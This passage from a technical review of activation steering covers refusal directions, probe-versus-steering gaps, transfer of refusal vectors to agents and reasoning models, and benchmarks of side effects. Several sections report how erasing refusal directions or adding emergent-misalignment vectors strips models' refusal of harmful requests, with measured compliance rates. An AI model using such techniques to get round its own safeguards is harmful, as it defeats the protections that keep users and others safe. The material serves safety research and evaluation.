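AUROC would help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Setting the threshold at the median target score would also help, and it needs no labels because half of the prompts are refusals. Son and colleagues found the same asymmetry in two newer models, with the opposite order of refusal training, and on 125 matched examples derived from another benchmark. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of their data, but all these checks also used accuracy. A steering vector has no threshold, so if the threshold caused most of the gap, the gap would be weak evidence about steering.

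### Adding and erasing refusal directions

Son and colleagues also steered the three further-trained models with both refusal vectors, adding each vector while the model read safety and knowledge control prompts that it would normally answer. Refusals increased only slightly in Gemma, moderately in Qwen and most in Llama, where both vectors caused large increases on both kinds of prompt. The knowledge vector therefore increased refusals on safety controls in Llama, even though the knowledge probe was only 63% accurate on safety prompts in the same model. The steering and probe results aren't perfectly comparable, because the steering vectors were differences of means and the probes were classifiers fitted separately.

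The parts of the vectors specific to each type of refusal affected the reason the model gave for refusing. In an example from one matched pair, the knowledge part made the model cite missing information, while the safety part made it cite safety concerns. These tests do not show whether steering caused collapse, because the researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and did not score coherence.

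Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 refusal directions derived from harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, among others. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing more harmful prompts and refusing more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. In this case, differences between the vectors were little help in predicting the main side effect.

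This is consistent with the gradient account, in which a vector's effect depends on its alignment with the target's gradient. Two vectors of equal length, each with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the gradient, have the same first-order effect even if they are almost at right angles to each other.

Erasing a direction transfers less well than adding one. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, refusals of unsafe requests nearly disappeared, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction was enough to induce refusal and to remove refusals of harmful requests, but even five directions could not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as when the model was instructed to refuse everything.

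A plausible explanation is that several internal signals can each lead to refusal. Adding any one of them can make the model refuse, but erasing one leaves the others in place. A developer who has tested a refusal vector only by adding it therefore cannot assume that erasing it will prevent refusals in the same contexts.

### Why a direction can reveal a behavior without controlling it

A probe can separate two groups of activations along a direction that doesn't work for steering, because a model may represent a property in more than one place, and steering requires a direction to which later layers respond. Suppose the truth of a statement affects two coordinates of the activations, but later layers use only the second. A probe that uses the first can classify statements perfectly, yet adding to that coordinate will not change the output.

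Probes also use directions that only help cancel noise. Suppose the first coordinate contains a truth signal plus random noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). True and false statements differ on average only along (1, 0), so steering with the probe's direction would also change the second coordinate, which carries no truth signal, and later layers may respond badly. A difference of means avoids this problem in the example, but it can still pick up a signal that later layers ignore. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also separately examines how many dimensions of a correctness direction affect the output and how many only correlate with correctness.

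Ying and colleagues tested whether their truth directions control answers as well as they detect lies. They added each direction at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured, on 1,024 factual questions, how strongly the model favored the correct answer over a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the task-specific directions raised the difference in log-probability by 0.05, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.93.

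The direction that worked for detection in every task therefore made the model slightly less accurate when used for steering. Ying and colleagues suggest it may be a sum of specific directions, only some of which affect the answer, like the probe (1, 1) in the earlier example. The test also favored some of the specific directions, because they came from factual statements similar to the test questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. All the effects were small. They were largest where the model already strongly preferred the right answer, and steering made almost no difference where it preferred the wrong one. The experiment used one model and one steering strength, so it is only modest evidence that general truth directions are poor steering vectors.

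If a probe transfers, its direction still separates the two groups in the target context, but we still don't know how the target's later layers will respond when a vector moves the activations along that direction. A probe's failure to transfer is also weak evidence that steering will fail, since a misplaced threshold or extra scatter can ruin the probe's accuracy without changing the vector's effect. For example, Luikham's deception vectors steered best when they came from a token where a probe was barely better than chance.

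## Tests in agents and in models that reason before answering

Most of the experiments so far steered a model while it answered a single question in a chat. An agent reads longer instructions, calls tools and acts over several turns, and a reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. Refusal vectors built in chat still work in agents, but the steering strength required can change by more than a third, and attempts to predict that change have failed.

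### From chat to an agent

Pinto first published his paper on steering in agents in July 2026, and later replaced it with a version that compares refusal vectors in chat and in an agent across a wide range of strengths. In chat, the model receives a request and answers it. In the agent, the same request appears word for word inside a format called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, names an action, reads the result and repeats. The agent prompt also describes the available tools and is three to five times as long as the chat prompt. The tools are dummies that always return the same results.

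He built the vectors from chat prompts, following Arditi and colleagues, and added them at every token in both settings. He tested six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, in eight combinations of model and steering direction, five toward refusal and three away from it. For each combination, he used about 200 requests and at least five strengths, with random vectors of the same length for comparison.

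### The half-effect strength

For each setting, Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the refusal rate at different strengths. The curve has four parameters: its level at low strength, its level at high strength, its steepness and its midpoint. The midpoint is the strength at which the vector achieves half of its full effect. It is called the EC50, after the drug concentration that produces half of a drug's maximum effect. The difference between the settings is

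shift = EC50 in the agent − EC50 in chat

A positive shift means that the agent needs stronger steering. Strength has no common unit, so comparisons between models should use the ratio of the two EC50s instead. For steering toward refusal, the results were:

| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent | Shift (95% interval) | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 1.21 |
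| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.24 (−1.30 to 0.82) | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 0.62 |

The fifth vector, for OLMo-2-7B, is missing because its output collapsed.

Gemma's shift is about 70 times that of Qwen2.5-7B, but the ratios are nearly the same. The smaller Qwen model had no clear shift, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's, even within the same family.

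The Llama result is the least certain. It is the only clear positive shift among the combinations that passed Pinto's checks, and it is too small to determine its size from the strengths he tested. When he applied a stricter rule that excluded the highest strengths, the shift stayed positive but its interval included zero. The evidence that some agents need less steering than chat is therefore stronger than the evidence that others need more.

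The chat prompt also contains an instruction that encourages compliance, which the agent prompt lacks. This difference is unrelated to agents, but it could make refusal harder to induce in chat and so exaggerate the negative shifts of Qwen and Gemma. It had no clear effect in an earlier test on one model, but that test used only one steering strength and a vector that steered away from refusal.

The study also has a single author, covers only small open models and uses a custom set of dummy tools instead of an established agent benchmark. Pinto dropped incoherent outputs before fitting the curves, which left only eight usable pairs at one strength in one accepted combination. Evidence about long episodes is also limited. At the agent's EC50, he could confirm that at least 73% of Llama's episodes lasted five turns, but he could confirm this for only 4% of episodes in the weakest accepted combination.

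### Why a ratio at one strength misleads

A simpler way to measure transfer is to divide the vector's effect in the agent by its effect in chat at the same strength. Pinto used this ratio in the first version of the paper, *Present but Rescaled*, for vectors that steer away from refusal. It ranged from 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B, and he described some models as amplifying the effect in agents and others as weakening it. He also cited Yi's result as evidence that the effect can change sign. He later corrected this, because a ratio of 0.43 means a weaker effect, not a reversed one.

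The revised version no longer uses this classification. Pinto recalculated the ratio at every strength in five combinations, and in all five it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For steering toward refusal, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.05 to 0.835 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the classification of either model depends on the strength tested.

A vector can also seem to transfer perfectly, with a ratio near 1, even when the EC50 has shifted a lot. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 53, although one model's EC50 rose and the other's fell by more than a third. Both strengths are well above the EC50s, where the curves are almost flat and a sideways shift makes little difference. Only 9 of the 80 pairs that Pinto compared had opposite shifts but overlapping ratios.

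The ratio's crossings of 1 show that the agent's curve differs from the chat curve by more than a sideways shift. If a shift were the only difference, the curves would have the same lowest and highest levels, and the ratio would approach 1 at high strengths but never cross it. In Pinto's tests, too, a sideways shift explained the agent's results better than a vertical stretch in all five combinations, but in three of them the distance between the curves was not constant. A developer who needs a particular refusal rate, such as 90%, should compare the strengths that produce that rate rather than rely on the EC50 alone.

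### A false shift caused by collapse

The OLMo-2-7B agent described earlier shows how collapse can corrupt such measurements. Pinto calculated its refusal response from coherent outputs only, so the response was nearly perfect at a strength of 30 even though most outputs were incoherent. At a strength of 43, 2 of 200 outputs were coherent, and the response fell to about zero.

Those two outputs made the fit unreliable. The fitting procedure gives more weight to points with less uncertainty. It could not calculate the uncertainty of this point, which had almost no data, so it used the smallest allowed value and gave the point the greatest possible weight. The fitted curve sloped downward, with a midpoint of 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat. This shift of +20.4 suggested that the agent needed more than twice as much steering. Using the point where the observed responses first crossed the halfway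 level instead gave a shift of −3.6.

Pinto excluded this result with a general check. As steering grows very strong, the prompt matters less, so chat and agent should respond more alike. He estimated the strength at which the real vector separates the two settings no better than random vectors do, and rejected a combination if either EC50 was above it. Two of the eight combinations failed. The check does not detect when agents stop following the tool format, which also happens at high strengths.

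In the accepted combinations, nine of ten curves had an EC50 clearly below the strength at which coherence had fallen halfway, so the shifts in those nine curves probably reflect changes in refusal rather than broken text.

### Which part of the agent setting matters

*Present but Rescaled* turned a chat prompt into an agent prompt one step at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the full change raised the effect ratio by 0.36. Adding the format instructions, which tell the model to write thoughts, actions and observations, raised it by 0.375. The agent's role description, the tool list and the tool outputs each made no clear difference. The format instructions also accounted for the stronger effect in Gemma-2-9B and the weaker one in Yi-1.5-9B.

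These tests used the ratio at one strength and vectors that steer away from refusal. Pinto later reanalyzed the Gemma data using the EC50 and again found that the format was responsible. Tool outputs may matter more for other behaviors. With a sycophancy vector, a confirming tool output increased the effect, while an opposing one had no clear influence.

In three model families, the component that steering added at the final layer was 0.83 to 1.16 times as large in the agent as in chat, so the agent's longer prompt did not dilute the vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, this component dipped slightly at each tool output but did not fade over successive turns. A probe would therefore still detect the added direction in the agent, even where the effect on refusal had changed considerably. This fits the first-order account, in which the context changes how later layers respond to the same vector.

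Pinto also tested three simpler explanations:

- Agent prompts might produce longer activations, making a vector of fixed length relatively weaker. This predicts shifts in the same direction for every model, contrary to the results for Llama and Qwen.
- The unsteered activations might already point partly along the vector, and more so in one setting. This did not reproduce the shifts.
- The same strength might move the activations by different amounts in the two settings. Correcting for this did not change the sign of any shift, though he could test only three combinations from two models.

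Steering can affect a model differently in two contexts even when its unsteered behavior is the same in both. In one test in *Present but Rescaled*, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of 159 requests before steering, in chat or as an agent. At a steering strength of 24, it refused 25% of them in chat and 92% as an agent.

### Two failed forecasts

Pinto's first forecasting rule used only the unsteered model. If the model refused less often as an agent than in chat, the rule predicted that a vector steering away from refusal would have a larger effect in the agent. This was clearly wrong for Yi-1.5-9B, whose unsteered refusal rate was 52 percentage points lower in the agent than in chat, but where the vector's effect was less than half as large. For the other five models, either the rule made no prediction or the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was too close to 1 to count. The opposite rule,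 that less refusal leaves less room for a further reduction, was right about Yi but did not explain the differences among the other models.

The second forecaster predicted the shift in EC50 by running the steered model without generating any text. Pinto gave tokens positive or negative weights according to how strongly they indicate refusal or compliance. He then steered the model on each prompt and averaged the weights using its next-token probabilities. This average measures how far the vector moves the model toward refusal at the start of its reply. A single formula converted the chat and agent measurements into a predicted shift, with no settings adjusted for individual models.

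He tested the forecaster on four existing cases by predicting each from the others, and compared it with three alternatives. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

| Predictor | Average error in the shift | R² | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 9.39 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| How well tokens read from intermediate layers indicate the behavior | 68.83 | −312.88 | 4 of 4 |
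| The model's sensitivity to small disturbances | 2.96 | 0.908 | 3 of 4 |
| Pinto's forecaster | 0.28 | 0.999 | 4 of 4 |

The table is weak evidence for the forecaster, even though its results look almost perfect. All four shifts were negative, so always guessing "negative" would also have got every sign right. The high R² depended on one way of scaling the measurements, and every scaling considered defensible in Pinto's audit gave an R² below zero. The uncertainty ranges for the two best predictors' errors also overlapped heavily.

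Pinto ran the decisive test on a new model, Gemma-3-12B. Before measuring its curves, he registered a prediction of the shift's sign and its rank relative to the others, along with two conditions that would count as failure. The Gemma agent reached half effect at 62% of the chat strength, and the prediction met both conditions for failure. He reported it as refuted and did not revise it to fit the new result.

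This failure to predict the EC50 from a next-token measurement is a reason for caution about the gradient method described earlier, which would also estimate a vector's effect from unlabeled target prompts. It does not refute that method, which predicts how weak steering changes a chosen output score, while the EC50 depends on the whole curve and on a reply that may come several turns later.

### Other vectors in agents

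Some vectors transfer well to new tools. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a vector, built with a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter, that makes an agent call tools more often. It also worked on six tools absent from the source data. For five of them, it had a larger effect than a vector of equal length built for that tool. For the sixth, SQL, its effect came within 12% of that of the tool's own vector. With stronger steering, 90% to 100% of calls still went to the appropriate tool.

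An EC50 is useful only if the effect follows a curve with a single midpoint. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns across five traits in an agent. Vectors for autonomy and deference worked better as strength rose, until the output suddenly collapsed. A vector for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at intermediate strengths, then produced a new, stable behavior at higher strengths. The only effect of the vectors for persistence and caution about risk was to stop the agent from asking the user questions.

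Neither the accuracy of the probes behind these vectors nor the vectors' lengths predicted which pattern would occur. The paper concludes that collapse depends on a vector's direction as well as its size, but one of its examples is weak support for this. At a multiplier of 3, the deference vector caused collapse and the autonomy vector did not, but the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so it also gave a much larger push.

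### Honesty vectors over many turns

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* provides the best evidence on longer conversations. The researchers built an honesty vector by contrasting replies in which a model admits a past failure, such as missing a security flaw, with replies in which it deflects. They chose steering strengths using single replies, then tested those strengths in conversations between a steered assistant and an unsteered copy of the model playing the user.

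Over five turns, honesty steering in Llama-3.3-70B remained effective and the text stayed coherent. Adding the same amount at every token caused the most repetition, both within and between turns. Adding a compassion vector in the same way was more damaging, as coherence declined over ten turns. The strengths had all passed a coherence test on single replies, so such a test can miss damage that builds up gradually. The damage may build up because the model processes its own steered text at every turn, which moves the context further from the one used for calibration.

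Two selective methods caused less repetition and kept the compassion conversations coherent. They steer a token's activation only when a probe places it on the dishonest or dismissive side of a threshold. However, in Llama, activations from ordinary exam questions and instructions often lay near or below the honesty threshold, so one method steered them unnecessarily and reduced the model's abilities. The other method moves activations near the threshold only slightly, and it did less harm.

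The selective methods also had a large effect in Among Us, a game in which impostors try to deceive the other players. Steering only the two impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with the other. Win rates alone cannot show how much of the increase came from honesty, since impostors who played worse would also lose more often.

### Steering models that write out their reasoning

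Training a model to reason can make a steering method ineffective. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained to write out its reasoning. They steered both models along probe directions for cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. In the ordinary model, the share of biased answers ranged from 31% at a strength of 5 to 69% at −5, with no incoherent output. In the reasoning model, the share varied by only 5 percentage points, with no consistent trend, although a probe could still detect the bias.

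Liu and Sreedhar used the same scale in both models, and they say that a calibrated method might still work. The vector may have stopped working in the reasoning model, or it may only need a larger multiplier. Their results cannot show which without a full curve of effect against steering strength for that model.

For refusal, part of the explanation may be that the written reasoning also influences the final decision. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a refusal direction in the same reasoning model on 100 harmful requests. The direction's effect depended heavily on the reasoning, which could counteract the steering or preserve part of its effect after the steering stopped. The result comes from one model, and Yang and colleagues did not test which statements in the reasoning were responsible.

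The timing of steering also matters. *REACT* (2026) describes a defense that steers the model toward a safe refusal when a request appears risky, by changing the activations once, early in the reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the share of safe responses from an 8-billion-parameter model by 53 percentage points without increasing refusals of harmless requests. With the direction and size of the change held constant, the benefit was large at the first five positions tested and faded over the next three. A probe for risk became more accurate at later positions, so the best position for detecting risk was again different from the best position for steering.

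The edit had most of its effect by changing the next token, and the model then continued its reasoning from that token. A small early change can therefore grow as the model writes, and a forecast based only on activations at the end of the prompt would miss that growth.

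## Benchmarks of what safety-related steering does to other behavior

The experiments so far mostly measured whether a vector still changes its intended behavior. Several benchmarks instead measure how steering one behavior affects many others. Nearly every vector in them has side effects. Most are small, but some are larger than the intended change. Steering toward the same goal can also cause different side effects in different models.

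### How SteeringSafety scores unintended change

Siu and colleagues released the SteeringSafety benchmark in September 2025 and revised it in 2026. Its 18 datasets cover nine categories of behavior, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, truthfulness, and moral and political judgment. Another category, social behavior, includes flattering users, trying to befriend them, claiming human traits, and favoring certain brands.

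The benchmark steers Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to reduce refusal, two kinds of bias and two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict a text the model has just read, and extrinsic hallucinations are made-up facts. The hallucination vectors are the closest in the benchmark to honesty vectors because they contrast correct or supported answers with incorrect or unsupported ones. Two of the five steering methods erase a difference-of-means direction, and three add a vector.

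In their refusal experiments, Siu and colleagues only tested vectors that remove refusal. They cite earlier findings that vectors that increase refusal make models refuse everything, and their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

The benchmark measures the intended effect as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to a perfect 1, so the effectiveness is 0.5. The measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

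entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average covers the datasets outside the steered category. If three datasets do not change and a fourth drops by 20 points, the entanglement is 10 points, although the average drop is only 5. If one dataset rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is again 10. The measure therefore emphasizes large changes and counts improvements as side effects. The revised version also gives the share of each squared total that comes from harmful changes.

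### Removing refusal and reducing hallucination

This table gives the entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods, with the harmful share in brackets.

| Measured category | When removing refusal | When reducing hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Social behavior | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) |
| Truthfulness | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – |
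| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) |

Removing refusal changed almost every behavior except reasoning. It consistently made models more flattering and more inclined to befriend the user. The effects on moral judgment and agreement with toxic statements were severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen, so removing refusal does not always make a model more toxic. Truthfulness mostly improved.

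These averages probably understate the side effects of successful refusal removal. In the standard setting, the five runs that erased a direction raised compliance with harmful validation requests to between 54% and 80%, while the nine runs that added a vector left compliance below 7%. The averages combine both groups, so most of the runs they include barely changed refusal.

Hallucination steering usually had smaller side effects, but they were erratic. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the benchmark, hallucination steering shifted political answers by anywhere from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. Side effects also depended on the steering method. Two methods reduced Llama's extrinsic hallucination by similar amounts, but one also reduced intrinsic hallucination while the other increased it.

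Siu and colleagues hypothesize that unrelated behaviors may share directions because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, but they did not test this.

### What the filter on output change does

In the standard setting, a filter rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. The limit is an average KL divergence of 0.1 in the next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt. This is 100 times the limit Azizi and colleagues used, and it allows the probability of any set of possible next tokens to change by up to 22 percentage points on average.

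Without the filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. For example, one vector-adding method raised Llama's compliance with harmful validation requests to 58% without the filter, but to only 1% with it. In Gemma, no direction for one of the erasing methods passed the filter, so the standard results leave out that combination. The filter made little difference for bias, changing the chosen settings in only 2 of 30 runs.

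The filter is a simple forecast that uses unlabeled prompts to reject risky settings before the full evaluation. Part of its benefit comes from choosing weaker steering, so the comparison does not show how well it would distinguish harmful from harmless vectors that are equally effective. It also checks only one token on one kind of prompt, and settings with large side effects still passed.

An alternative is to steer only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts that need steering. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to the filtered level. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions, so the condition triggered too often. In Llama, conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination still left the model partly willing to answer harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral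 judgment.

### Why a test needs both sides of a question

A benchmark can cover many categories and still miss damage within one of them. Suppose a vector meant to reduce flattery makes a model disagree with everything. The unsteered model always agrees that cats are better pets than dogs and never agrees that the Earth is flat. After steering, it agrees with neither. A test with only these two statements would suggest that steering had removed flattery and left factual judgment intact.

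Buchan's dual-stance test avoids this mistake by pairing each statement with its opposite. He tested Llama-3-8B on 25 topics, prompting it to answer as a friend in casual conversation. On seven topics the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. For example, it agreed in every trial that cats are better than dogs and in 95% of trials that dogs are better than cats. The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement.

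The vector reduced agreement on the seven flattery topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It reduced agreement with true statements by only 14%, from a starting rate of 96% (the 20% given earlier comes from a different comparison). The vector is therefore partly selective, even though the contrast used to build it doesn't distinguish flattery from justified agreement.

The geometry of the activations did not explain this selectivity, because the vector overlapped almost equally with the two kinds of agreement even though they occupied clearly different regions. A simple measure of behavior predicted it much better. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the unsteered model's two agreement rates, which is high only when the model agrees with both sides. This lower rate correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.88. On 12 new topics, predictions from a formula fitted to the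 original topics correlated with the results at 0.84. The measure is less useful for factual topics, where it is usually close to zero because the model rejects the false statement, so it cannot show which true statements will lose support.

Buchan also changed the prompt while keeping the vector and its strength the same:

| Prompt | Flattery topics: before → after | True statements: before → after |
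|---|---|---|
| Casual friend (source context) | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral question | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert assessment | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

With the neutral prompt, there was almost no flattery to remove, and the damage to true statements was about nine times as large as in the source context. A developer who tested both sides of every question but used only the casual prompt would have judged the vector nearly harmless. The result is based on three true statements and about 30 answers for each prompt, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, this is one of the few direct demonstrations that changing the context can increase a side effect while removing the benefit.

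### Harmless goals that weaken refusal

Steering toward a harmless goal can also weaken refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built vectors from ordinary instructions for two goals a company might have: reducing unnecessary refusals and producing JSON output. They then gave the steered models 400 plainly worded harmful requests.

With the vector against unnecessary refusals, Llama-3-8B answered 38.5% of harmful requests, up from 2%. The benefit was tiny, because the model refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests without steering and none with it. This vector is a refusal vector with the sign flipped, so its effect on harmful requests is not surprising.

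The JSON vector is stronger evidence because its source data had nothing to do with safety. In Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to 11.5%. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the output probabilities most at the first few tokens, where a model usually starts to refuse or answer.

In a preliminary test, adding harmful prompts to the source data for the compliance vector reduced the loss of refusal and preserved the benefit. A source context that includes the situations where damage would matter may therefore produce a safer vector.

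*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a 2026 safety audit, reports that steering vectors, as a side effect, weakened models' resistance to harmful requests in some cases and strengthened it in others. The vectors also made models refuse more harmless requests. Removing the vectors' refusal component reduced these effects but did not fully restore the models' original safety.

### Broad harm from narrow vectors

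Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can cause the same effect. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding prompts, and averaged the difference in their activations. They then used this average as the steering vector, adding it to the original model's activations.

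Without steering, six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters gave coherent harmful answers to at most 4% of requests on two safety benchmarks. Steering raised the rates to between 11% and 62%, higher than the fine-tuned model's rate in every case. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate in the one model they were tested on.

A control experiment suggests that not every vector from fine-tuning on code has this effect. A vector from secure code produced no harmful answers at the same strength, and 612 of the 613 answers were coherent. However, the model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 10% of requests on one benchmark and 15% on the other, so a vector can fail to reproduce a problem in the model it came from.

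The main result from Cao and colleagues is mostly evidence of lost refusal, because they measured compliance with harmful requests, while the original work on emergent misalignment emphasized harmful answers to open-ended questions. They also added three times the average difference between the two models, so the steered model was not simply a copy of the fine-tuned one. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the difference without scaling it up produced a harmful answer to only 1 of 313 requests.

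That test also shows how a collapse in coherence can be mistaken for safety. The rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and zero at 5. It fell because most answers had become incoherent, not because the model had become safer. At a strength of 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent.

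### How often steering causes drift and collapse

Steering usually causes at least small changes in other behavior. Siu and colleagues measured 990 score changes on datasets outside the steered category, of which 52% were harmful, 35% were beneficial and 13% were exactly zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, accounting for 84% of the sum of squared changes. But many of the changes may be trivial, because some datasets have only about 110 test prompts, so one different answer moves the score by almost a percentage point.

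Collapse was much rarer in SteeringSafety, judging by the rate of invalid answers, the only measure that could reveal it. On seven of the eight multiple-choice datasets, steered models gave invalid answers at most 4% of the time. On the eighth, a set of political questions, 67% of Llama's answers and 35% of Gemma's were invalid under filtered steering. Siu and colleagues then scored those questions by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, which measures political preference but does not show when a model fails to answer. They do not report how often unsteered models gave invalid answers, so steering may not have caused all of them.

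The benchmark could also have missed other failures because it limits written answers to 64 tokens, too few to reveal the endless responses that Raj found.

How often collapse occurs depends mainly on which strengths researchers test. In Buchan's study, at least 88% of responses contained a readable yes or no at every strength up to 2, but fewer than 68% did at a strength of 4. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a similar pattern for honesty and compassion vectors. Adding the same amount at every token lowered scores on all three ability benchmarks even at the chosen strengths, and performance collapsed when the researchers increased those strengths. By contrast, SteeringSafety found small effects on reasoning, but its filter excludes the most disruptive settings.

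Loss of safety behavior can amount to collapse even when the text stays coherent. In Cao and colleagues' largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, steering raised the rate of coherent harmful answers from 2% to 58% on one benchmark and from 4% to 62% on the other. The model lost most of its safety behavior, and a check for garbled text would not have detected the loss.

These collapse rates depend on the steering strengths researchers chose. They usually choose strengths that work well and avoid obvious damage, or deliberately increase the strength until the model fails. A developer therefore cannot use any of these rates to estimate how likely a particular vector is to cause collapse.

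### Side effects on unfamiliar prompts

Most of these benchmarks record damage after steering but don't test whether anyone could have predicted it. They also rarely measure a vector's side effects in both its original context and a new one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. Its benchmark, SteerScope, compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. The target behaviors are 500 general concepts, most of them unrelated to safety.

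Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method using English prompts and kept it for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target concept often appeared as strongly as before, but the side effects tended to grow, mainly because answers became less relevant and less fluent. So even if the intended effect transfers, that isn't evidence that the side effects will stay the same. They also found that increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

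The models in these benchmarks are mostly small. SteeringSafety's main results come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and SteerScope's two models have 2 and 9 billion. Larger models may not be safer to steer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that steering disturbed refusal more in larger models. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 gave more harmful answers under steering than the 4-billion-parameter version. SteeringSafety's ranking of methods was fairly stable across three sizes of Qwen2.5, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

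A developer could use these benchmarks to decide which side effects to test for. Predicting a new vector's side effects is a separate problem, which Ong and colleagues studied across 67 behaviors. Researchers still disagree about whether a vector's overlap with directions such as refusal helps predict them.

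## Forecasting side effects before steering

A developer can find a vector's side effects by steering the model and measuring them, but checking dozens of behaviors at several strengths takes a huge number of runs. Ong and colleagues did this for three models, then tested whether a calculation on unsteered text, which takes much less compute, could have predicted the results. The calculation predicted the direction of large side effects fairly well but their size poorly. They also found that overlap with a refusal vector, a common warning sign for lost safety, did not predict changes in refusal, which contradicts earlier work.

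### Measuring side effects among 67 behaviors

Most of the 67 behaviors are ordinary for an assistant, such as showing empathy, being thorough, using analogies and writing unit tests. A few concern safety, including strict refusal and detecting harmful intent. None contrasts true with false answers, so the results apply only indirectly to honesty vectors.

For each behavior, Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behavior and one suppressing it. They kept a vector only if it reliably moved its own behavior in the intended direction. That left 52 vectors in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B, but they measured side effects on all 67 behaviors.

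A side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it, so they used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each of 67 behaviors, they ran all 96 prompts at five steering strengths and generated four responses per prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 responses per model. A larger language model scored every response on every behavior, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

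To estimate the effect of steering A on behavior B, they fitted a straight line to B's scores for each prompt as the strength of A's vector increased, then averaged the slopes:

M(A→B) = average over prompts of (slope of B's score against the strength of A's vector)

This slope is similar to steerability, but it is calculated for every measured behavior instead of only the steered one. Multiplying the slope by the width of the strength range gives the total change in a behavior's score. If behavior B's score rises steadily from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.4 at the highest, the total change is 0.4 points.

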